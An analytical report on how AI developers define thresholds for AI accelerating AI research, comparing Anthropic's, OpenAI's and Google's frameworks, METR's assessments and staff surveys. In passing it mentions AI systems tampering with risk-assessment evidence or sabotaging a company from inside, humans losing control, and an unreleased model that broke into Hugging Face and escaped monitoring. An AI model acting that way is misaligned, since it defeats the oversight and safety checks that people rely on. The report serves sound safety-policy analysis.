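# How to Define a Threshold for AI-Driven Research Acceleration

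## What a research-acceleration threshold is for

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which set out what dangerous things their models might one day do, how the companies will find out whether the models can do them, and what protections they will put in place when the models can. This report refers throughout to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

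All three companies worry about AI systems that speed up AI research itself. This danger is more abstract than most of the others in these documents, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Each company has a research-acceleration threshold, the level of AI contribution to AI research at which it says stronger safeguards are due. Some definitions of that level refer to the pace of progress, some to the skill of a human engineer, and some to the replacement of whole research teams.

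### Threshold, assessment, safeguards

A case from cybersecurity shows how a framework operates. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches the upper one, Critical, needs them while it is still in development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI suspected that a new model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it ran further tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts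 the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

A research-acceleration threshold has the same three parts, but the assessment draws on different evidence. When testers assess whether a model could help a terrorist, they have to allow for an outsider who tries harder than they did. Nobody outside is likely to try harder to speed up AI research than an AI company does, so Google can also count information about its own progress as evidence, alongside tests of the model. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it says whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. All three companies make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, at OpenAI the leadership decides on the advice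 of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and at Google internal governance bodies decide.

The measures that a threshold triggers vary widely between companies. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires strong security controls at its High threshold and, at Critical, a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards that match the danger. Google uses a scale from the research institute RAND that rates how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress and level 4 for one that could do the work of any of its research teams. Google must also judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes, but it can keep developing the model in the meantime. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI-development activities,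 use AI to search the logs for threats from both staff and AI systems, and fund unconventional security research. Separately, it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own.

Only one of the three frameworks attaches an unconditional halt to the research threshold, and only at the upper level. Anthropic promises to delay development, but only in circumstances that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one.

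On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's website, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve future ones, and a delay of at least six weeks to the training of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Neither measure is on the list of safeguards that Anthropic attached to the threshold in July. Declaring such a threshold met seems to work more as a public admission that the company now owes people an account of what it will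 do than as an automatic trigger for specific measures.

### Why speed is a danger of its own

OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks would appear faster than its oversight practices could catch them and that, at worst, humans could lose control of the AI system itself. Google worries about society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Anthropic adds that faster AI research could by itself very quickly lead to every other danger in its policy, as well as dangers the policy doesn't cover.

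This makes the research threshold unusual among the thresholds. Faster research harms nobody directly, but it shortens the time people have to notice the other dangers and prepare for them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate at which progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. Anthropic also says in its policy that by the time a company reaches the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and a careful assessor would then have to ask whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

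### What AI progress consists of

The usual list of inputs to AI research is research labour, compute, data and algorithms. Research labour is the work of thinking up ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, whether people or AI systems do it. Compute is processing by computer chips. A laboratory uses some of it for experiments that try out ideas, mostly at small scale, and some for the big training runs that produce the models. Data is the text, code and worked problems from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the network and the training procedure.

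Research uses labour and experimental compute to produce better algorithms and data. A training run then combines these with training compute to produce a new model. AI assistance mainly adds labour and does not supply more chips, so a laboratory could do far more research than before without its models improving faster by the same factor.

Effective compute is a way of counting hardware and software progress on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, where the gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Suppose a laboratory trains this year's model with three times last year's compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same performance. The new model is then about as good as one that last year's methods would have produced with nine times last year's compute:

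growth in effective compute = 3 (compute) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 9

Better data, which has no separate term in this sum, counts as an efficiency gain if it lets a model reach the same performance with less compute.

The figures are illustrative and come from a footnote in Anthropic's policy. They don't measure any real company. The example laboratory uses them from here on. Its compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, so its effective compute grows 9× a year.

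If this laboratory went twice as fast, it would fit two years of progress into one and grow 81× a year. It ordinarily grows 9× a year, and growth multiplies from year to year, so two ordinary years take it from 1 to 9 and then from 9 to 81. Growing 18× a year would make it only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

A logarithmic scale gets rid of the trap. Call a factor of 3 one unit, so that

units = log₃(growth factor)

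and 3× is one unit, 9× is two and 81× is four. Units add up where factors multiply, which means that we can double or halve a pace in units a year just as we would a speed in miles an hour. The example laboratory does two units a year at baseline, one from compute and one from algorithms. At twice the pace it does four.

| Pace relative to baseline | Units a year | Yearly growth in effective compute | Algorithmic growth this takes if compute still grows 3× |
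|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 | 9× | 3× |
| 1.5× | 3 | 27× | 9× |
| 2× | 4 | 81× | 27× |
| 3× | 6 | 729× | 243× |

In the last column, money and chip supply hold compute to its one unit a year, so algorithms have to provide the other three. Algorithmic progress therefore has to triple for overall AI progress to double.

The example also assumes that each unit improves models' capabilities by roughly the same amount. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, while the dangers come from what the finished model can do, and the two may not always grow at the same rate.

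### Four tests for a definition

Each candidate definition of the threshold has to track the danger, be measurable, trigger early enough for people to act, and prevent the developer from avoiding the threshold by redefining it.

Roughly, the danger is that AI progress speeds itself up and outpaces the work of making AI safe. A threshold can miss this because a laboratory's pace and AI's share of its research can change independently. If investors paid for the example laboratory's compute to grow 9× a year instead of 3×, its pace would rise from two units to three without any help from AI. Conversely, AI might do most of the research in a laboratory whose overall pace stayed flat because of a chip shortage. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its threshold would not be met in a case like that.

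Research acceleration has proven hard to measure. OpenAI tracks a risk only if someone can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Anthropic admits that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The best evidence of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, as Zinner recounts. METR's broader estimate for October, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models at close to twice its earlier pace, though the true figure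 might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. For the example laboratory, that would be 2.6 to 6 units a year, and a threshold set at a doubling is in the middle of that range. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

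Timing matters because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time it reaches High, so that the large investments are in place at Critical. Yet Anthropic, in the filings that Zinner compares, warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the event, and then added that this had already happened. Regular reporting only partly solves the problem, because at twice its baseline pace the example laboratory makes a year's worth of ordinary progress between two half-yearly reports. A higher threshold makes the delay more serious. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, objects that one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold, a fivefold speedup sustained for several months, would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate first. That is correct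 if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace produces 35 months of progress. A threshold that triggers too early also does harm, because Google expects its strongest security level to carry "substantial innovation costs", and a company that bears them unnecessarily will be slower to accept them again.

The developer can also redefine the threshold, since it both writes the wording and judges whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic added a research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again that April and July. In November, Anthropic was close to the threshold and considering another update to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. I don't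 think any of this is evidence of bad faith.

The July revision, for example, settled a real ambiguity about laboratories whose pace is flat. But people outside the company have trouble telling whether a revision clarifies the threshold or weakens it, and the pressure to revise is greatest when the old wording is about to constrain the company.

Some checks exist. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a record of the changes, and its board must approve the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company's mission. Outside evaluators would be a stronger check. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had no external evaluators. It proposes a halt once AI systems succeed half the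 time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. That would leave a developer very little room to redefine the threshold. The drawback is that the threshold would be less closely tied to the danger, because the length of the tasks a model can finish doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

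## Thresholds set as a multiple of the pace of AI progress

A pace threshold compares how fast AI is improving with how fast it improved during an earlier period, before AI systems contributed much to the research. A developer reaches the threshold when the current pace is a stated multiple of the earlier pace. Anthropic uses a multiple of 2 and OpenAI uses 5. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has proposed 3.

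The best argument for this approach is that it measures the outcome people fear, regardless of whether AI systems do the research alone, help people do it, or share the work with people in some way nobody foresaw.

Events at Anthropic in 2026 support the argument, because a developer that only asked whether its models could replace its researchers might have answered no all year while its pace doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people still controlled the company's research in October, and that much of the speedup came from their using AI models as assistants. The models were nonetheless improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

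Davidson (2025) argues in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that laboratories are slowed by having to wait for new chips and the money to buy them. Each laboratory also knows roughly how many chips its rivals have, so it can rule out a sudden acceleration by one of them. If AI speeds up software research, waiting for chips will slow laboratories less, and chip counts will be less useful for ruling out a sudden acceleration. A laboratory that tracked its own pace would notice if it accelerated in this way, even if nothing visible from outside had changed.

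### Anthropic's doubling

In March 2025, Anthropic set out a threshold with the label AI R&D-5. The company would consider it reached if, within one year, it observed or projected two years' worth of growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. The baseline was the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic estimated by multiplying three yearly factors:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training enhancements) ≈ 35

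Post-training enhancements are improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. At 35× per year, two years of growth is 35 × 35 = 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×. The rounding hardly matters, since 1,000× growth would take 1.94 years at the same rate.

The factor of 3 is less certain. Anthropic called it an informal estimate, and on a logarithmic scale it accounts for nearly a third of the assumed pace. If the true factor were 2, two years' growth would be about 550×, and if it were 4, about 2,200×. Because growth compounds, a laboratory that used the fixed figure of 1,000× would still be acting at 2.2 or 1.8 times the true baseline pace instead of 2, which is a tolerable error. Applying the fixed figure to a slower baseline causes a larger error. For the example laboratory, whose effective compute ordinarily grows 9× a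 year, 1,000× would mean 3.1 times its usual pace.

AI R&D-5's title also didn't match its definition. The title referred to a model's ability to cause a dramatic acceleration, but a large increase in chip investment could have met the definition without any help from AI. Because the definition tracked the world's most capable model, a rival's breakthrough could also have put Anthropic over its own threshold.

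Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, keeps the multiple of 2 but changes most of the surrounding definition. No later version seems to have appeared by the start of December. Anthropic now considers the threshold reached if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic reworded this condition in 2026 to exclude laboratories whose overall pace is flat.

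In the policy's example, a laboratory's effective compute ordinarily grows 9× a year, doubling every 3.8 months. At the threshold, it grows 81× a year, doubling every 1.9 months.

The new baseline is stricter than the old average. Anthropic compares the current pace with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also with the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. The pace has to be double both, so the faster baseline sets the threshold. Suppose the example laboratory averaged two units a year before AI began to help (a unit being a factor of 3 in effective compute), but averaged 2.5 units a year over its fastest three generations. Under an average baseline, it would reach the threshold at four units a year, or 81×. Under the July policy, it would need five units, or 243×. The stricter baseline prevents a laboratory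 from mistaking a return to its earlier fastest pace for acceleration caused by AI, but the warning comes later.

The word "expects", by contrast, lets Anthropic act on a forecast, as it did in its November filing. Yet Zinner points out that the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He seems right that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But this difference makes pace thresholds awkward to apply, because they measure the pace of a company or the whole field, while many safeguards apply to particular models. A company that reaches a pace threshold still has to decide which models need those safeguards.

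### OpenAI's fivefold speedup

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has two alternative tests. The first is whether an AI agent is superhuman as a research scientist. This is a leading indicator, which should appear before the dangerous acceleration does. The second is a lagging indicator, which appears only once the acceleration exists. A model meets it by "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of completing a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies a 2024 pace of one generation every 20 weeks.

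If "several months" means six, the laboratory would produce six and a half generations before it met the test. At the 2024 pace, that many generations would have taken two and a half years.

A fivefold speedup in overall progress would require an even larger speedup in algorithms, because laboratories can't build data centres fast enough for compute to speed up as much. The example laboratory would have to go from two units of progress a year to ten. Compute would still supply only one, so algorithms would have to supply nine instead of one, a ninefold speedup. The exact figure depends on how a laboratory's progress divides between compute and algorithms, but nearly all the extra progress would have to come from research.

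OpenAI published this wording in April 2025, and the rewrite that Constantin reported doesn't seem to have produced a successor yet.

### Davidson's threefold speedup in software

Davidson's threshold is AI that could make a laboratory's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress includes improvements in training algorithms, data, prompts, fine-tuning and the programs that let a model act as an agent, but not increases in compute. If the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halved every 12 months in 2020–23, it would halve every four months at the threshold.

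Davidson gives several reasons for choosing 3. He thinks a threefold speedup would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. It would also mean three halvings a year, so better training algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system. He also expects that progress might become even faster soon afterwards. He calls the proposal a rough research note, and the choice of 3 rests more on judgement than on calculation.

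Since a laboratory shouldn't wait for the dangerous level before acting, he adds two warning signs. He says it should pause at either one unless strong protections are in place, including an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions and security that can keep out a state.

One warning sign is a doubled pace, which he defines as three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long period guards against flukes. These are less of a concern if AI is very likely the cause, so one year's worth of progress in six months is then enough. He wants laboratories to measure their pace every two months and, if they see this warning sign, to pause at least temporarily while they work out the cause.

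The other warning sign is that AI can do many research tasks on its own. It is included because a laboratory might jump straight from ordinary speed to triple speed. Davidson suggests a set of ten research tasks, chosen so that a model that fails at least half of them could not plausibly triple the pace. The test only has to rule out a large speedup, not predict the speedup accurately.

Davidson's threshold of 3× software progress is nearly the same as Anthropic's threshold of 2× overall progress. If the example laboratory's software progress triples while its compute grows as before, its overall pace exactly doubles. Davidson's warning sign, 2× software progress, corresponds to 1.5 times the old overall pace. Under Anthropic's factors for 2018–2024, software's share of progress is somewhat larger, about 60%, so Davidson's threshold corresponds to 2.2 times the old overall pace and his warning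 sign to 1.6 times.

The same conversion lets us apply Davidson's proposal to Anthropic. The Indian Express reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, so software progress must have sped up by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, depending on which of the two divisions we use. This is well past Davidson's warning sign and a little short of his danger level. The comparison is loose, because METR measured benchmark scores instead of effective compute and used a later baseline than 2020–23. But METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so under Davidson's proposal Anthropic would probably have had to pause or show that its protections were ready.

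### How much progress happens before each threshold

The multiples have different effects partly because the rules take different lengths of time to confirm. Suppose a laboratory's pace jumps overnight from normal to exactly the required multiple and stays there. The table shows how much progress the laboratory would make before it met each rule, measured in months of progress at the old pace. For Davidson's rules, the figures include only software progress.

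| Rule | Pace | Time to confirm | Progress by then | Progress beyond normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-5, by observation alone | 2× | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Davidson's warning sign | 2× (software) | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| The same, if AI is very likely the cause | 2× (software) | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| OpenAI, if "several" means three | 5× | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |
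| OpenAI, if "several" means six | 5× | 6 months | 30 months | 24 months |

OpenAI's rule looks acceptable here. If "several" means three, it allows no more extra progress than AI R&D-5 would have allowed on observation alone, because a fivefold speedup takes much less time to confirm than a doubling.

A gradual acceleration changes the picture. Suppose instead that the pace itself doubles every year, so that it is 2× after one year and 4× after two. The progress made by the time the pace reaches a multiple *m* is then

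progress = *T* × (*m* − 1) / ln 2

where *T* is the time in which the pace doubles, here 12 months, and ln 2 is about 0.69. This time all three multiples refer to overall pace, and the last column shows the further progress if the laboratory then needs six months to build its safeguards and holds its pace steady while it does so.

| Multiple | Time until the pace reaches it | Progress by then | Progress while safeguards take six months |
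|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 3× | 19 months | 35 months | 18 months |
| 5× | 28 months | 69 months | 30 months |

A laboratory makes twice as much progress before reaching a 3× threshold as it does before reaching a 2× threshold, and four times as much before reaching a 5× threshold. These ratios hold however quickly the pace doubles, because the progress is proportional to *m* − 1. Under these assumptions, a laboratory takes 16 months to go from 2× to 5×, and in that time it makes more than four years' worth of progress at the old pace.

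### Is a fivefold threshold too late?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates about three years' worth of progress. It reads "several months" as six and assumes that the pace stops rising once it reaches 5×. Six months at 5× account for two and a half years, and the climb from 1× to 5×, when progress is already faster than normal, can account for the rest. If the climb is gradual, the estimate is much too low. In the scenario where the pace doubles every year, the climb produces 69 months' worth of progress and the six months at 5× add another 30, for a total of more than eight years.

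OpenAI can reasonably reply that the lagging indicator is only one way to reach Critical, and that the leading indicator might be met first. The essay dismisses the leading indicator on the grounds that it is already too late once an AI is better than the best human researchers. OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman research-scientist agent" well enough to tell whether that's right.

A stronger reply is that the lower threshold, High, should come long before either. OpenAI defined High as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Another online essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judges that this is "not too high" and that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. But for self-improvement, High triggers only security controls, which help against theft of the model but do little to slow the laboratory that owns it.

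What a developer must do on reaching a threshold also matters. OpenAI's Critical threshold triggers a halt, whereas Anthropic can continue after reaching its doubling. An early threshold gains time only if the developer uses that time. A halt is so expensive that a company may reasonably want overwhelming evidence first, and a sustained fivefold speedup would be hard to mistake for luck.

The essay's claim about measurement is weaker. It warns that a fivefold speedup over several months might fall within the measurement error. As evidence, it cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of how long pre-training algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a factor of three. But that interval measures uncertainty about the pace of progress, while a threshold depends on the ratio between two paces. If the same method overstates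 progress by half both before and after AI begins to help, the error cancels in the ratio. METR's interval for the ratio at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is narrower than Epoch's for the pace, and 5 is far outside it. However, METR had a year of data and access to unreleased models, and a few months of public results would give a wider interval.

On balance, the critics are right that 5× is too late to be the only pace-based trigger, though it might serve well as the last of several. OpenAI has no pace-based trigger below 5×, so a laboratory that followed its framework could double or triple its speed before any rule about speed applied. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to supplement its own threshold with earlier or more easily measured ones that carry lighter requirements.

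### Generations, months and aggregate capabilities

None of these calculations can settle a real case until the developer defines its terms. In OpenAI's example of a generation, the length depends on which dates are used. The company previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. It announced o3 later in December and released it in April 2025. The gap was 14 weeks from preview to announcement, 19 weeks from full release to full release, and 31 weeks from preview to full release. One fifth of the 2024 time could therefore be anything from about three weeks to about six.

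The number of models a company trains is no better guide. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Generations have become very short if each of these models counts as one, and if none does, someone has to specify how large an improvement makes a new generation.

OpenAI can fix "several months" more easily, by specifying a number. Anthropic's July policy has a similar gap that is easier to overlook. It sets a minimum length of three generations for the baseline period but no minimum for the acceleration. It describes a doubled rate as two years' progress in one year, but doesn't specify whether the rate must last a full year. If Anthropic measured over only a few months, a single unusually good model could look like a doubling.

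Whether a company has crossed such a threshold can depend on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with the Mythos models, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding the unreleased models made that explanation hard to maintain and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An earlier estimate, six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore measure a slower pace than the company does.

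The term "aggregate capabilities" does not make clear whether Anthropic means its own capabilities or the whole field's, or how to add them up. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, doubling the pace means gaining twice as many points a year, but it is an open question whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much added danger as one lower down.

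Saturation is a more practical problem. A benchmark saturates when models get nearly everything right, so it can't measure further improvement. Suppose one model scores 50% on a test, the next 90% and the one after that 98%. The gain has fallen from 40 points to 8, but the last model may have improved just as much as the one before it. If too many of the tests behind an index saturate, progress appears to slow even as models become more capable, and a pace threshold isn't triggered when it should be. New, harder tests solve this only if enough older models are also tested on them to provide a baseline.

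OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published in late November 2026, proposes perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a shared basis for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Text has no maximum score for models to hit, so perplexity can go on registering improvement after ordinary tests saturate, although some unpredictability will always remain.

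According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

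Of perplexity's weaknesses, the difficulty of comparing laboratories matters least for a pace threshold, because each laboratory can compare itself with its own past. Its failure to capture reasoning matters much more. OpenAI's example of a generation is the improvement from o1 to o3, and because both are reasoning models, perplexity could miss much of that improvement.

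## Thresholds set by comparison with a human researcher

A developer can set the threshold at the point where a model could do the job of a human researcher, rather than at a given pace of research. The main advantage is that staff can try out a new model in an afternoon, before it has affected their progress. Establishing that the pace of research has doubled takes months of results. Testing a particular model also shows the developer where to apply its safeguards.

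There may be very little time for such a decision. Before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, it set aside 24 hours to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Testers can learn a good deal in a day about what a model can do, but nothing about its effect on the pace of research, because it hasn't had one yet.

Researcher equivalence should also come early in the process that leads to faster research. A company whose AI could do a researcher's whole job could run thousands of copies as soon as it had the chips, which would presumably speed up research. The threshold is also easier for people outside the field to understand, because they have some idea of what a junior researcher does, while most of them don't know what a factor of 1,000 in effective compute means.

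### The definitions

Anthropic introduced its version, AI R&D-4, in March 2025, one level below AI R&D-5, the doubling threshold. It required that an AI be able to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The word "fully" made this demanding, since a model that did 90% of the job and left the rest to colleagues didn't qualify. "Remote-only" limited the comparison to work a person can do through a computer.

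A model that reached AI R&D-4 needed security strong enough to stop thieves without state backing. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers never intended and explaining how the company had reduced them. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

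OpenAI's High threshold uses a more senior person, a "highly performant mid-career research engineer", but requires less of the AI, which doesn't have to replace the engineer. The AI's impact has to match that of giving every OpenAI researcher such an engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. A model could meet the threshold by doing a few parts of an engineer's job extremely fast and none of the rest.

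Because the High threshold is defined by impact, whether a model meets it also depends on how much researchers use the model. This makes the threshold similar to a measure of uplift, which is how much more the same people produce with AI than without it. To apply the definition strictly, OpenAI would have to know how much a human assistant for every researcher would have achieved, but it has presumably never hired enough engineers to measure this.

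OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could mean an agent that beats the best people at every part of the job or one that is better on balance. This ambiguity is a serious gap in a definition that triggers a halt. Suppose an agent writes code and runs experiments better than anyone alive but chooses research questions no better than a graduate student. If it only has to be better on balance, it might already qualify. If it has to be better at every part, it won't qualify until it also chooses questions better than the best people do, and by then its other skills may be far beyond human.

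OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could close the gap. The company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 because the existing document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to Constantin, the decision followed two cybersecurity events: Astra may have reached Critical, and an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Self-improvement may therefore not have been the most urgent concern.

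The break-in shows a risk of any threshold that depends on judging models one at a time. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

### How Anthropic applied AI R&D-4

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which reports its tests of the model and its conclusions. At first, Anthropic relied on automated benchmarks to decide whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. These benchmarks could only rule that out. An entry-level researcher can do most short research tasks, so a model that fails at them can't replace one. But a model that passes them might still be unable to do the job, which also involves weeks of self-directed work with other people.

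This worked until models began to pass the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the model a score of 0.604 on a set of scaled-down research tasks, just above the company's limit of 0.6. On another test, Opus 4.5 made a piece of low-level code run 252 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup. The model still fell short on other tests. It solved 21 of 45 harder software problems, and the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 69% of the complex tests, against a limit of 90%. But Anthropic considered most of its machine-learning tests too close to their ceiling to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it asked its own staff.

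Eighteen Anthropic employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of the company's programming tool, Claude Code, each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. It had decided in advance to consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. Nobody said yes, although two people called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was 2×.

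The rule was lenient, because Anthropic would have ruled the threshold out even if eight of the 18 had said that the model could fully replace a junior colleague. If the people who know a model best were that evenly divided, it would be sensible to conclude that the company didn't know whether the model had reached the threshold. Using the median also mattered, because the mean estimate was 3.2×.

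The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) describes a survey of 16 employees from a wider range of roles, with no rule fixed in advance. Anthropic asked them whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, its grade for entry-level researchers, within three months and with better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model was already good enough.

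Anthropic contacted all five people who had given the more worrying answers. Some had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged being in a "gray zone" and thought it highly likely that near-future models could cross the threshold.

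METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found many problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 such answers would have been compatible with a risk that few safety assessors would accept. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or a blank where people could write any percentage.

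The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold applied, and the key question was in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate.

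METR considered the small sample a lesser problem, but even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had said no, up to 17% of its technical staff could have believed the opposite, at 95% confidence. METR also doubted whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work, and the respondents' estimates of their productivity gains from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence is good but only became available after the release, so it can't support the kind of early decision that makes researcher equivalence attractive.

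After Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, whether or not the model had reached AI R&D-4. It already had the security that the threshold required, so the formal decision on Opus 4.6 changed little in practice. Applying safeguards as a precaution is a reasonable way to deal with a blurred threshold when the safeguards are easy to adopt. It is less suited to a threshold that requires halting development, because a company is unlikely to halt each time it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold.

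### What replaced it

Later in February 2026, Anthropic's new policy dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had covered two dangers, since an AI that works like an employee could sabotage the company from inside and also supply it with cheap research labour. OpenAI had already separated the two dangers in April 2025, when it took self-improvement out of a broader category called Model Autonomy.

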